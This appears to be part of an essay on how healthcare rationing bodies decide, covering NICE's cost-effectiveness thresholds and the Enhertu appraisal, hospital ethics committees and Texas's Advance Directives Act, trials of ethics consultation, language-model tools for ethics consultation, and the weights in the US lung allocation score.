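Until April 2026, NICE normally accepted drugs with an ICER below £20,000 and generally refused those above £30,000. Between those thresholds, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was, as DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains. The standard range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE has applied it to both new and ongoing appraisals. The drug in the example would therefore have been too expensive before April but could pass today. For ultra-rare diseases,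 NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000.

The government made this change as part of a trade deal with the United States. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the NHS in England could spend 25% more on new medicines. NICE could not adopt the new range until the health secretary directed it to, and it argued that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, and it expected the higher range to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. The manufacturers' trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

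Other patients may lose, because money spent on a new drug is not available for anything else. NICE refused two Alzheimer's drugs in June 2025 and warned in *The benefits of Alzheimer’s treatments donanemab and lecanemab remain too small* that funding them could displace other essential treatments. The economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that existing NHS services produced a QALY for about £13,000, which would make even the old threshold too generous. If that estimate still held, the £20,000 in the example would buy about 1.5 QALYs elsewhere, compared with 0.5 from the drug.

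A second change came in August 2026, when NICE adopted new utilities for the questionnaire it uses to measure quality of life. Life-extending drugs now tend to look better value, and drugs that improve life without lengthening it tend to look worse. Higher utilities for illness would have this effect. Suppose the utility of living with a disease rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A drug that adds a year with the disease then gains 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, while a drug that lifts patients to 0.9 gains 0.3 QALYs a year instead of 0.4. Lamb (2026), writing for the manufacturers' trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, argues that the effect on access needs careful monitoring.

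### The Enhertu appraisal

Daiichi Sankyo and AstraZeneca sell Enhertu (trastuzumab deruxtecan), a drug for HER2-low advanced breast cancer, in which the cancer cells carry small amounts of the protein HER2. In a trial of 557 people, it extended survival by around seven months compared with chemotherapy. NICE accepted that the drug worked but rejected it in a first draft decision because of its cost (pharmaphorum's *NICE turns down Enhertu in “devastating” move, says charity*).

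NICE's *Trastuzumab deruxtecan for treating HER2-low metastatic or unresectable breast cancer after chemotherapy* (2024) describes who contributed to the decision. Daiichi Sankyo supplied the trial evidence and the economic model, and an independent assessment group checked them. Patient experts described the strain of living with a disease that treatment can only delay. Others who responded to the draft added that many patients are of working age and care for young children or older relatives. The committee acknowledged the effect on patients' lives, but its method leaves out effects on their work and finances. NICE also excludes committee members with a conflict of interest from an evaluation, which is stricter than stopping them from voting.

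Clinical experts had more effect on the calculation. The assessment group objected that the trial's patients were younger than those the NHS would treat. The experts replied that doctors would give the drug to younger, fitter patients anyway because these patients tolerate its side effects better, and the committee agreed.

The main dispute was about how long patients would live beyond the trial's follow-up period. The company's survival curve implied a benefit lasting more than ten years. The assessment group thought this implausible, because almost all patients had stopped the drug and seen their cancer progress long before then. The committee used the group's curve for Enhertu but accepted the company's higher utilities for life after progression.

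The committee applied a severity weight of 1.2 and was willing to accept up to about £30,000 per QALY, the top of the range, partly because the drug was innovative. The company, the assessment group and the committee all used the same trial, but with a confidential discount included, the company's ICER was below £30,000 and the other two were well above it.

After NICE issued a final draft refusal of Enhertu in March 2024, oncologists and a charity appealed. UK Breast Cancer Group and Breast Cancer Now's *Joint appeal* (2024) argues that the committee chose the wrong survival curve. It also objects to the severity weighting, which in 2022 replaced a more generous rule for drugs for people near the end of life. The old rule allowed up to about £50,000 per QALY, and the appellants said Enhertu would have qualified. The charity's petition received 140,000 signatures in two weeks.

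An appeal can succeed only if NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that was unreasonable on the evidence it had. In its reply, NICE (2024) ruled out the complaint about severity because the committee had followed the published method, and appeals cannot challenge the method. The appellants then cited a new report to show that some patients might benefit for more than ten years. NICE (2024) refused a hearing in April because the committee had not seen the report, which was still under embargo.

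Price talks failed too. In July, NICE confirmed the refusal and blamed the companies for failing to offer a fair price. The companies said NICE had wrongly classed the disease as medium severity, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down*. NICE could point out that it had recommended 17 of the 22 treatments given extra weight for severity, and that the new rule had helped people with cystic fibrosis, whom the old rule excluded. Later talks also failed, although the health secretary intervened (NICE).

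NICE recommended Enhertu in September 2026. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) attributes the decision to the higher threshold and the new utility values. The price the NHS pays is still confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change mattered or whether a bigger discount helped. Scotland had funded the drug since December 2023. About 1,000 people a year in England are eligible, so the delay after the final refusal affected roughly 2,000.

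Other appeals have been more successful. After hearings in January 2026, panels upheld complaints from the makers of the Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab (Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals*). They found that NICE had given the companies too little time to respond to estimates of what infusions would cost. According to Lilly's *Appeal letter* (2025), the company received some of this information six days before the committee met. The panels also found that NICE's assessment of the effect on carers was unreasonable. The decisions reopened the appraisals but did not secure funding, and both companies were still in talks with NICE in July.

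### Four conditions for a fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed judging bodies like these by a standard they called "accountability for reasonableness". They argued that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about principles, such as how much priority to give the sickest, so a rationing body needs a procedure that the losers can accept as fair. The standard has four conditions. The body must publish its decisions and reasons (publicity), and the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to sharing limited care (relevance). People must be able to challenge decisions, and the body must revise them when new evidence or arguments appear (revision and appeals). Someone must ensure that the body meets these three conditions (enforcement).

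| Condition | American formulary committees | NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish the list and its conditions, but seldom the reasons or rebates | Publishes detailed reasons, but not discounts or exact ICERs |
| Relevance | Clinicians weigh the evidence, but rebates can decide the tier | Hears patients, clinicians and companies, but leaves out effects on work |
| Revision and appeals | Patients can seek exceptions quickly and appeal refusals | Appeals cover procedure and reasonableness, but not the method |
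| Enforcement | Regulators enforce deadlines and conflict rules, but rarely examine the reasons | The NHS must fund recommended drugs, and courts can review decisions |

NICE is much more open about its reasons than American plans are. A patient can read why it refused Enhertu and which assumptions mattered most, whereas a patient facing step therapy usually sees only the requirement. American plans handle exceptions better, though. A doctor in England can ask the NHS to fund a refused drug for one patient, but generally has to show that the patient differs clinically from others with the same condition and would benefit more. A woman with typical HER2-low cancer could not show this, however much she wanted the extra months.

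The new threshold is harder to reconcile with the relevance condition. NICE described the increase as a way to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. A patient whose clinic loses money to pay for more expensive drugs could fairly ask why a trade deal should affect how care is shared out. Ministers can answer that voters can remove them and that economic growth funds the NHS, but these reasons concern the national economy more than patients' needs.

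NICE's appeal process could not consider whether 1.2 was a fair severity weight for incurable breast cancer. NICE's board could, and after a review it decided to keep the weighting, as Breast Cancer Now's *We respond to NICE Board decision to not make changes* records. It makes sense to separate challenges to a method from challenges to one decision, because otherwise each appeal could change the rules for one drug, but people affected by a bad method then have to wait for the next review.

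### Objections to the method

Disability campaigners object that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives. Suppose a drug adds two years of life and £48,000 in costs. For people otherwise in full health, that is £24,000 per QALY. For people whose lasting disability gives them a utility of 0.6, the same two years count as 1.2 QALYs and cost £40,000 per QALY. NICE can reply that it assesses a drug for everyone with the condition and does not calculate a separate cost per QALY for disabled patients. This protects a wheelchair user with breast cancer, but it does not help when the condition being treated is the disabling one. Some analysts count every added year of life equally, which removes the disadvantage but gives no extra credit to a drug that lets people spend those years in better health.

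US law reflects the disability objection. The Affordable Care Act bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. A 2024 federal rule on disability discrimination also restricts measures that give less value to extending a disabled person's life. These restrictions do not remove the budget limit, and American insurers still ration care, with less public explanation than NICE gives.

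The committee's values may also differ from the public's. In a 2013 survey of over 4,000 British adults, Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes found support for giving priority to severe diseases but not for a special premium for the end of life. The Enhertu petition could suggest otherwise, but petitions attract people who can picture the patients who would gain from a drug, and nobody can name the patients who would lose if the NHS cut another service to pay for it.

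Confidential prices weaken publicity because outsiders cannot check the result. The Enhertu appellants complained that NICE had blacked out the survival graphs they wanted to dispute. Companies offer the NHS larger discounts when other countries cannot see them and demand the same, so patients might lose access to some drugs under full disclosure. But a survival curve does not necessarily reveal a price, and NICE could require stronger reasons for hiding clinical evidence than for hiding a discount.

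### A procedure that software could copy

Formulary committees and NICE may offer a model for settling these conflicts, whatever the right threshold may be. The procedure combines a general rule with published reasons, individual exceptions and scheduled reviews. A hospital could apply it to software that recommends a prostate biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 10%. The hospital would publish that threshold and explain how many unnecessary biopsies it accepts for each cancer found. A man who would accept a biopsy only above 20% could have his own threshold recorded without proving that he was medically unusual. The hospital would also set a date to review the threshold and study the exceptions beforehand. If many patients had asked for 20%, that would be evidence that the general rule was wrong for more than a few of them.

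## Hospital ethics committees

A hospital ethics committee starts with one patient whose family and doctors already disagree about what to do next, whereas NICE and formulary committees write rules before any particular case arises. Since 1992, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has required them to have some way of handling ethical problems, according to *Clinical Ethics Consultation*.

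### From a request to a recommendation

In most hospitals, anyone involved in a patient's care can ask for an ethics consultation, including the patient, a relative, a doctor or a nurse. Requests from nurses are valuable because nurses notice more conflicts. Among patients with long stays in intensive care, Studdert and Mello (2003) found that nurses detected every type of conflict more often than physicians did.

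The full committee, which may include doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains and lawyers, rarely meets about a single patient. Usually one consultant or a small team talks to the people involved and then brings them together. If the patient can't take part, a representative, often a close relative, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the professional body for ethics consultants, recommends a method called ethics facilitation. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) lists its five steps. The consultant gathers the facts, clarifies the concepts people are using, clarifies the ethical questions, helps identify a range of morally acceptable options, and helps the parties agree on one.

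Much of a committee's early work is separating facts from values. A doctor who calls a treatment futile may mean that it won't keep the patient alive, or that it will but the resulting life isn't worth the suffering. Medical evidence can test the prediction about survival, but whether the life is worth the suffering depends on the patient's values, and the doctor has no special knowledge of those.

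The consultant then rules out options that break the law, hospital policy or widely accepted ethical standards. Suppose a competent woman refuses an amputation, but her surgeon and her husband agree to go ahead. Because the woman has the right to refuse, an ASBH facilitator should not accept this plan, although a consultant who only wanted agreement might. The facilitator also should not simply announce the right answer, since that would take the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

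In *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 48 studies and found that consultants acted as mediators, as advisers who recommend a course of action, and sometimes as authorities who decide. In moral case deliberation, which is common in the Netherlands, a trained facilitator leads a discussion of the case, usually among staff.

In most places the recommendation is only advice. The consultant writes it in the patient's record, but the doctor remains responsible for treatment and needs consent from the patient or their representative.

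### A dispute over a ventilator

In an invented case, a 74-year-old man with severe pneumonia has been on a ventilator for 12 days. His doctors think he has a 10% chance of recovering enough to go home, and they want to stop ventilation. His daughter wants them to continue. A nurse asks for a consultation.

The consultant reads the records, talks to everyone separately, and learns that a doctor told the daughter there was "no point" in going on. He meant that a 10% chance didn't justify weeks of discomfort, but she thought the hospital had given up on her father because of his age. She says he would want everything done. When the consultant asks why, she recalls that he once chose gruelling cancer treatment for a small chance of a cure. She also remembers him saying, after visiting a friend in a nursing home, that he never wanted to live like that. Her brother can't get there until the weekend,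 and she won't decide without him.

The consultant advises against stopping treatment that day, because the man has shown he would accept hardship for a small chance of recovery. She also advises against continuing indefinitely, because of what he said about the nursing home. Her suggestion, which nobody else had made, is another week of full treatment, with everyone agreeing beforehand on which signs would count as improvement.

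Suppose the daughter's threshold for continuing treatment is a 5% chance that her father will go home, and the doctors' threshold is 20%. They disagree if his chance is 10%, meaning that ten of 100 men like him would eventually go home if treatment continued. Suppose that after the week's trial, 25 of the 100 have improved, and nine of those will go home (36%). Of the 75 who haven't improved, only one will (about 1%). The daughter and the doctors would now agree in every case, but the 75 would have gone through another uncomfortable week.

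The man doesn't improve. His son arrives, and the family agrees to stop the ventilator while the doctors keep his father comfortable. If the daughter had still objected, the consultant could not have overruled her. The doctors could have continued treatment, looked for another hospital to take him, or gone to court.

### Binding decisions in Texas

Under Texas's Advance Directives Act of 1999, an ethics committee's decision can allow a hospital to end life support against a family's wishes. By 2023, nearly everyone involved in end-of-life decisions had expressed frustration with the law, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). The Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals* describes eight months of negotiations that led to an amendment that year.

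The Texas Legislature's amendment, *H.B. No. 3162* (2023), limits the process to patients who cannot make or communicate decisions. If the treating doctor refuses to follow the patient's written directive or the family's request, a committee reviews the refusal. Life support continues during the review, and the treating doctor may not sit on the committee. The Texas Hospital Association notes that the family gets seven days' notice of the meeting, up from 48 hours. Besides close relatives, the family can bring up to four people, such as a lawyer or another doctor, and can respond to what the staff present. The family and the treating staff then leave while the committee decides. The committee must explain its decision to the family in writing.

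If the committee sides with the doctor, life support continues for another 25 days, up from ten, while staff help the family look for a hospital willing to take the patient. If an operation to insert a breathing or feeding tube would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient, the doctors must generally perform it when it is medically appropriate, and the 25 days start afterwards. A judge can extend the deadline only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital. After the deadline, the hospital may stop life support, but not pain relief. A family now has about 32 days from the first notice, compared with about 12 before.

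The physician Robert Truog objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that the Act makes hospital insiders act as judge and jury. The amendment keeps the treating doctor off the committee but does not require any members from outside the hospital. When deciding whether to extend the deadline, the judge does not decide whether the committee was right.

Keeping values out of the decision is also difficult under the Act. The amendment forbids any judgment on the patient's quality of life and directs the committee to consider five factors instead, including whether treatment would cause severe, lasting and measurable pain "not outweighed by the benefit". But members can't weigh pain against the benefit of staying alive without deciding how much life in that condition is worth. The law deals with this by declaring that a decision based on the five factors isn't a judgment on quality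 of life.

Tinslee Lewis was a baby with severe heart and lung disease. In October 2019, a Fort Worth hospital's committee backed her doctors, who believed that treatment was causing her pain with no hope of recovery. Her mother sued, and in 2020 an appeals court ordered the hospital to continue treatment, finding that the mother would probably win her claim that the process was unconstitutional. Tinslee went home in April 2022, aged three. Under the ten-day rule, she would have died in 2019 if her mother had not gone to court, though her survival doesn't settle whether the treatment was worth the pain to her.

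Defenders of the Act reply that doctors and nurses should not have to give treatment they consider harmful for as long as a family demands it. The search for another hospital is also a partial check on the committee. If no other hospital will take the patient, the committee's view is probably not unusual, although hospitals may also refuse because they lack beds or expect to lose money.

### Trials of ethics consultation

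Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the largest trial of ethics consultations in *JAMA* in 2003. It included 551 patients in adult intensive care units at seven US hospitals, all of whom had treatment that involved conflicts over values. The researchers randomly assigned 278 to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care. Death rates did not clearly differ between the groups. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that, among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent 2.95 fewer days in hospital, 1.44 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. There was no significant difference among survivors.

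The simplest explanation is that consultations helped people stop treatment sooner when the patient was going to die anyway. If consultants had often talked families into giving up on patients who would have lived, deaths should have been higher in the consultation group. A trial of this size could miss a small increase, but *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, which pooled ten trials of ethics consultation and other support for families, also found no overall effect on deaths (relative risk 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08). About 87% of the staff, patients and relatives interviewed in Schneiderman's trial found the consultations helpful. Nanavaty adds in *Benefits of ethics consultation* that patients' representatives did not feel coerced.

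Later trials have been smaller and less convincing. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which an ethicist got involved whenever a patient had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not anyone had asked. Of the patients and representatives surveyed, 74.8% in the ethicist's group were satisfied with care, compared with 83.6% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think families want an ethicist when there is no dispute.

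Chen and colleagues randomised 62 patients at a hospital in Taiwan to a consultation or usual care. They recorded a consensus about the goal of care for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group (85%) and 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group (24%). But they counted a consensus in the usual-care group only if the family and staff agreed, whereas in the consultation group it was enough that someone followed one of the options the consultant had suggested. Because of this difference, and because the researchers asked only staff whether there was a consensus, the true effect could be much smaller.

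The Cochrane review *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* found only four randomised trials up to 2018 and rated their evidence as very low certainty. None measured patients' quality of life, their involvement in decisions or the moral distress of staff. Bell and colleagues note that critics within the field dispute whether less treatment is the right measure of success. A family that wanted those three extra days might consider losing them a bad outcome.

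### Who does the work

Fox, Danis and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 600 US general hospitals for *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021), and 77% responded. They estimated that 86% of such hospitals have a consultation service and that these services handle about 68,000 cases a year, nearly twice as many as in 2000. The average is about 17 cases per service, but the median hospital had only three, and large teaching hospitals handle most of the cases.

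It is hard for an ethics committee to get good at consultations if it does only three a year. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making* reports 74 consultations in 18 years at a 365-bed children's hospital in Ohio, or about four a year. Low numbers could mean that staff settle most disputes themselves, or that people are afraid to ask for a consultation. In the Taiwanese trial, attending physicians made only 3 of the 16 requests about disagreements among staff, and nurses made the rest.

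In the 2000 survey, about two-thirds of the people doing consultations were doctors or nurses. Only 5% of consultants had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and Fox and colleagues found that education levels had not changed since. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service fell from 28% to 19%. ASBH has since introduced a certification exam, which should establish a minimum of knowledge. Consultants may not need a degree to run a difficult family meeting, but no trial has compared trained consultants with untrained ones.

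Most consultants also work for the hospital. Medicare generally pays US hospitals a fixed amount per stay, so shorter stays in intensive care, the main benefit in Schneiderman's trial, can also save the hospital money. Consultants can reply that, unlike the companies reviewing Medicare requests, they earn nothing extra when treatment stops. They also need to know the staff and get to the bedside quickly, which is easier for an employee. A hospital could keep those advantages and still add an outside member for disputes over life support.

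Ethics consultants rarely publish their reasons because the records are confidential, so families can't tell whether the hospital gave a similar patient different advice last year. Ethics consultation therefore does badly on Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition for fair rationing, which requires the reasons for decisions to be public. Hospitals could publish anonymous summaries, though people in a small town might still recognise the family.

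### What a discussion can change

A score has to take the parties' aims and the available options as given. In the ventilator case, software with a 10% estimate and a fixed threshold could only have recommended continuing or stopping. The consultant learned that the daughter had misunderstood the doctor and needed her brother there, and that her father had feared the nursing home more than the treatment. The daughter's view changed after she thought about that fear, and the extra week gave everyone an option they could accept.

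This flexibility is risky because a family that changes its mind may have given in to pressure from tired, confident professionals. A record of the agreement doesn't show whether the family was persuaded or just gave in. It would also be a poor label for training software, since it would leave out most of the conversation that led to the agreement.

Hospitals cannot hold an ethics consultation for every disputed decision. Medicare Advantage insurers alone refuse about 4.1 million requests a year, 60 times the number of ethics consultations nationwide. If each refusal took ten hours of staff time to discuss, the work would occupy more than 20,000 people full time. Consultations make most sense where the stakes are high and the parties have time to talk.

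### Language models in the consultation

Software could make ethics consultation cheaper. Even a small programme has to recruit, fund and manage specialised staff, as *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* notes. An early algorithm applied the four principles of medical ethics to fairly simple cases. It disagreed with human ethicists about a quarter of the time and could not explain its reasoning, according to *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*.

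Language models can give fluent explanations without understanding the case. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) covers a study in which researchers altered well-known dilemmas and found that models often still gave the familiar answer. In one dilemma, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents had consented, many models still advised overriding their refusal. Current models may make fewer such mistakes, but they would be serious in a consultation, where the right advice often depends on the details that make a case unusual.

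Human agreement isn't a simple standard for judging these tools either. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* compared three models with 12 physicians on ethics questions that the models had written. The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, while the physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time. Physicians and models agreed 57.9% of the time, so a physician was about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician.

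Some researchers have tried simulating the discussion itself. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had six characters, all played by OpenAI's o3 model, debate how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. He then replaced two of the characters and ran the debate again. Both panels voted four to two for ranking patients by their chance of survival, with a weighted lottery to break ties. But three of the four characters who took part in both debates changed their votes:

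| Character | Vote in first debate | Vote in second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive care nurse | Move ventilators to patients with better chances | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Move ventilators to patients with better chances | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Never move a ventilator to help someone else |

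Zohny concludes that the choice of members can change the reasoning and the coalitions even when the facts stay the same. That is plausible, and a committee could use such a simulation to find arguments it had missed. But each panel debated only once, and the model's answers vary between runs, so the same panel might vote differently if the debate were repeated. The consequentialist switched after estimating that the lottery would add about 75 quality-adjusted life years through public trust, fewer lawsuits and lower staff turnover, a figure the model seems to have made up. The simulation also can't replace a relative's memory of what a patient said, for example about a nursing home.

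Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, proposes building deliberation into decision support while leaving the decision to people. He draws on discourse ethics, a theory in which a rule is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it in open discussion. He favours tools that guide people through a decision over tools that steer them towards an answer chosen in advance. For the man on the ventilator, such a tool might prompt people to check whether anyone knew his views on dependence and whether a relative was missing from the discussion. The proposal is theoretical so far, and a developer would still choose what the tool prompts people to consider.

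A language model can also mediate between real people. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a group statement from each person's written opinion, then revises it in response to their criticisms. Zohny cites a study in which participants rated its statements as fairer and better than those of human mediators, and group members' views moved closer together. But they were discussing political questions, whereas a family in a hospital dispute may have a dying parent and depend on the other side for care. A hospital could try the system first on disagreements among staff, with a human consultant checking whether the final draft still includes the nurses' objections.

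## Organ allocation scores with published weights

Donated lungs usually last only hours outside the body, and an ethics consultation can take days, so the United States ranks the people waiting for lungs with a formula. The points it gives for each factor are public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Since March 2023, OPTN has used the lung composite allocation score, which combines urgency, expected benefit, fairness and travel in one number.

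### How the points add up

When a donor becomes available, a computer scores every medically compatible candidate and lists them from highest to lowest. The score is

score = sum over eight attributes of (weight × rating)

A rating describes the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight is the most points a candidate can get for an attribute, and the weights add up to 100. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the current weights, which took effect in May 2026.

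| Attribute | Who gets more points | Weight until May 2026 | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | People likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | People likely to live longer over the next five years | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | People with fewer compatible donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Immune sensitization | People whose antibodies rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
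| Height | People whom few donors' lungs would fit | 5 | 4.7 |
| Childhood | People listed before they turned 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past donation | People who once gave an organ themselves | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | People at hospitals near the donor | 10 | 15 |

The ratings involve value judgments too. For adults and older children, the urgency rating is

rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

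where d is the number of days the candidate can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. If d falls from 365 to 265, the candidate gains about 1.4 points. If it falls from 100 to 0, the gain is about 14.4 points. OPTN chose this curve to favour people who may not live to see another offer. A straight line would have treated each lost day alike, even with the same weight of 23.6.

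### Two candidates and one weight

Suppose two adults are waiting for the same pair of lungs. Candidate A can expect to live 100 days of the next year without a transplant, or 1,200 days of the five years after one. Her hospital is 750 nautical miles from the donor. Candidate B can expect to live 200 days without a transplant, or 1,300 after one, and his hospital is 100 nautical miles away. They get equal points for every other factor, so the table leaves those points out.

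| Points for | A, old weights | B, old weights | A, current weights | B, current weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.74 | 3.42 | 9.20 | 3.23 |
| Survival after transplant | 16.43 | 17.80 | 15.52 | 16.81 |
| Placement efficiency | 5.00 | 8.80 | 7.50 | 13.20 |
| Total | 31.17 | 30.02 | 32.22 | 33.24 |

Under the old weights, A gets the first offer. Raising the weight for placement efficiency from 10 to 15, and shrinking the others in proportion to make room, puts B first. The order flips at a weight of about 12.6. (OPTN changed the distance scale at the same time. The example uses the new scale throughout, so that only the weights differ.)

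Someone decided that distance should matter more, and A's doctors can see exactly what she lost as a result. Neither patient's health has changed, and no prediction has improved.

### Choosing the weights

The previous system had no explicit weights. It sorted candidates into groups, mainly by distance and blood type, and ranked them within each group by a medical score. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a statistical model to past match lists to find the weights that best reproduced the order of candidates. According to Farr (2022), proximity accounted for 81% of the old policy's implied score. Chandak and colleagues used much the same approach as Stewart's team to infer language models' priorities from the models' choices in 50 treatment dilemmas.

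OPTN then ran a public exercise from August to October 2020 to find out what people wanted. It used the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare goals two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. A participant might consider urgency twice as important as survival after transplant and four times as important as efficiency, and survival twice as important as efficiency. Those answers give weights in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. People are rarely that consistent. If the same person had called survival four times as important as efficiency, no set of weights would fit all three answers, and a standard averaging method would give 55%, 34% and 11%.

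The lung committee, made up largely of transplant specialists, also did the exercise. According to OPTN (2020), its members noticed a large gap between the role of proximity in the old policy and the priority that people gave to efficiency when asked directly. They discussed their differences and arranged to repeat the exercise.

The final weights only partly followed the preference exercises. Maryam Valapour, who works with the national transplant registry, reports that several rounds of preference analysis led to 15% for the three biological attributes and 20% for patient access, which covers being a child or a past donor. The policy kept the 15% but gave patient access 25%. For urgency, survival and efficiency, the committee wanted to see the consequences before choosing weights.

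It therefore simulated them. Lease (2021), in *Changes in Lung Allocation*, compares the old policy with the proposal:

| Simulated result | Old policy | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list within a year | 435 | 260 |
| Recipients who died within two years of transplant | 23.38% | 23.44% |
| Median distance between donor and recipient | 195 nautical miles | 353 nautical miles |

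Lowering the efficiency weight reduced deaths, but it had less effect below 10% than above it. Transplant rates also varied least between regions at a weight of 10%. Both findings supported choosing 10%, and a survey could not have produced them, because participants asked how much they cared about travel could not know how many deaths a given weight would cause. After public comment, the proposal went to OPTN's board in December 2021.

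People chose whether to take part in these exercises, so the results may not represent patients or the public. Few people took part. A similar exercise for kidneys in 2022 drew 431 participants (OPTN, 2022), while about 100,000 people are on the national waiting list. Very ill patients have a lot at stake in the weight for urgency, but they were probably among the least likely to complete a long questionnaire.

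### Fewer deaths, and a mistake about blood type

The early results are good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of national and multicentre studies, finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. OR Manager's *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (2025) describes a Columbia University study of 24,368 patients in which a smaller proportion died or left the list under the new score. The trade magazine RT reports that the most urgent 5% of patients were about a third as likely to die waiting as before 2017.

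Comparing results with the years before 2017 overstates the score's benefit, because OPTN widened the area for first offers that year. Before-and-after studies can't separate the formula's effects from those of other changes, such as a larger supply of donors. The score also gives weight to predicted five-year survival, and nobody can check those predictions until 2028.

Lung candidates with blood type O at first received fewer transplants under the new score, which the simulations had not predicted. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to anyone. The old system gave priority to candidates whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and the new score dropped that rule. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, recounts this history in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. OPTN corrected the score in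 September 2023, six months after launch.

The correction changed the rating for blood type but not its weight. About half of all donors are incompatible with a type O candidate. If the current blood type formula used that proportion directly, a type O candidate would get about 0.8 of the 5 points. OPTN rescaled the proportions so that type O, the hardest to match, gets all 5. That widened type O's lead over type A from about 0.7 points to 4.7. Transplant rates for type O improved, according to Sinha, although the review finds that the disparity persists.

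In October 2025, the lung committee planned to increase the weight for blood type further. OPTN (2025) reports that the committee's simulations suggested this would reduce the disparity without increasing total deaths or travel. A month later, the board instead cut the points for blood type.

### Skipped candidates and an emergency vote

The formula ranks candidates but doesn't determine who gets the organ, because a transplant team can decline an offer on its patient's behalf. Teams differ greatly in how often they do this. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) cites a study that found that how quickly patients get a transplant varies 16-fold between kidney centres. Some surgeons have more experience with difficult kidneys, so a patient's choice of hospital can matter as much as any factor in the score.

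The organizations that recover organs can also skip people on the list and offer an organ to someone further down. HRSA told the lung committee that about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. Yu (2026) reports in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* that 4,595 kidneys were allocated this way that year, at least ten times the 2020 number. The median position at which coordinators left the list order fell from 393 to 28. Coordinators used to do this mainly after hundreds of refusals, but now they often do it before they can know that a kidney is hard to place.

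One committee member calculated that following the list could take 11 hours for 20 candidates, because centres get an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each candidate. Some members thought skipping some candidates was necessary to keep organs from going to waste.

HRSA's analysis linked the rise in skipped lung candidates to the score introduced in 2023, because wider sharing puts more hospitals near the top of each list. The board asked the committee for a fix. In the simulations, a 15% efficiency weight with a steeper penalty beyond 400 miles cut the median travel distance by about 100 miles and the number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, by less than the margin of error.

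On 17 November 2025, all 12 committee members who voted chose to leave the weights unchanged and keep monitoring, because skipping was already declining. When asked for a fallback, nine chose the 15% weight and three abstained. HRSA replied that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list (OPTN, 2025). Three days later, the board adopted the 15% weight as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

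The board had a fair reason to act, because published weights have little effect if coordinators ignore the ranking. But the predicted benefit was modest, and the predicted harm would be hard to detect. An HRSA official suggested that two months of data would show whether the change worked. That might be long enough to measure travel and skipping, but a registry representative warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a change that soon, and that some patients might survive the longer wait but reach surgery much sicker.

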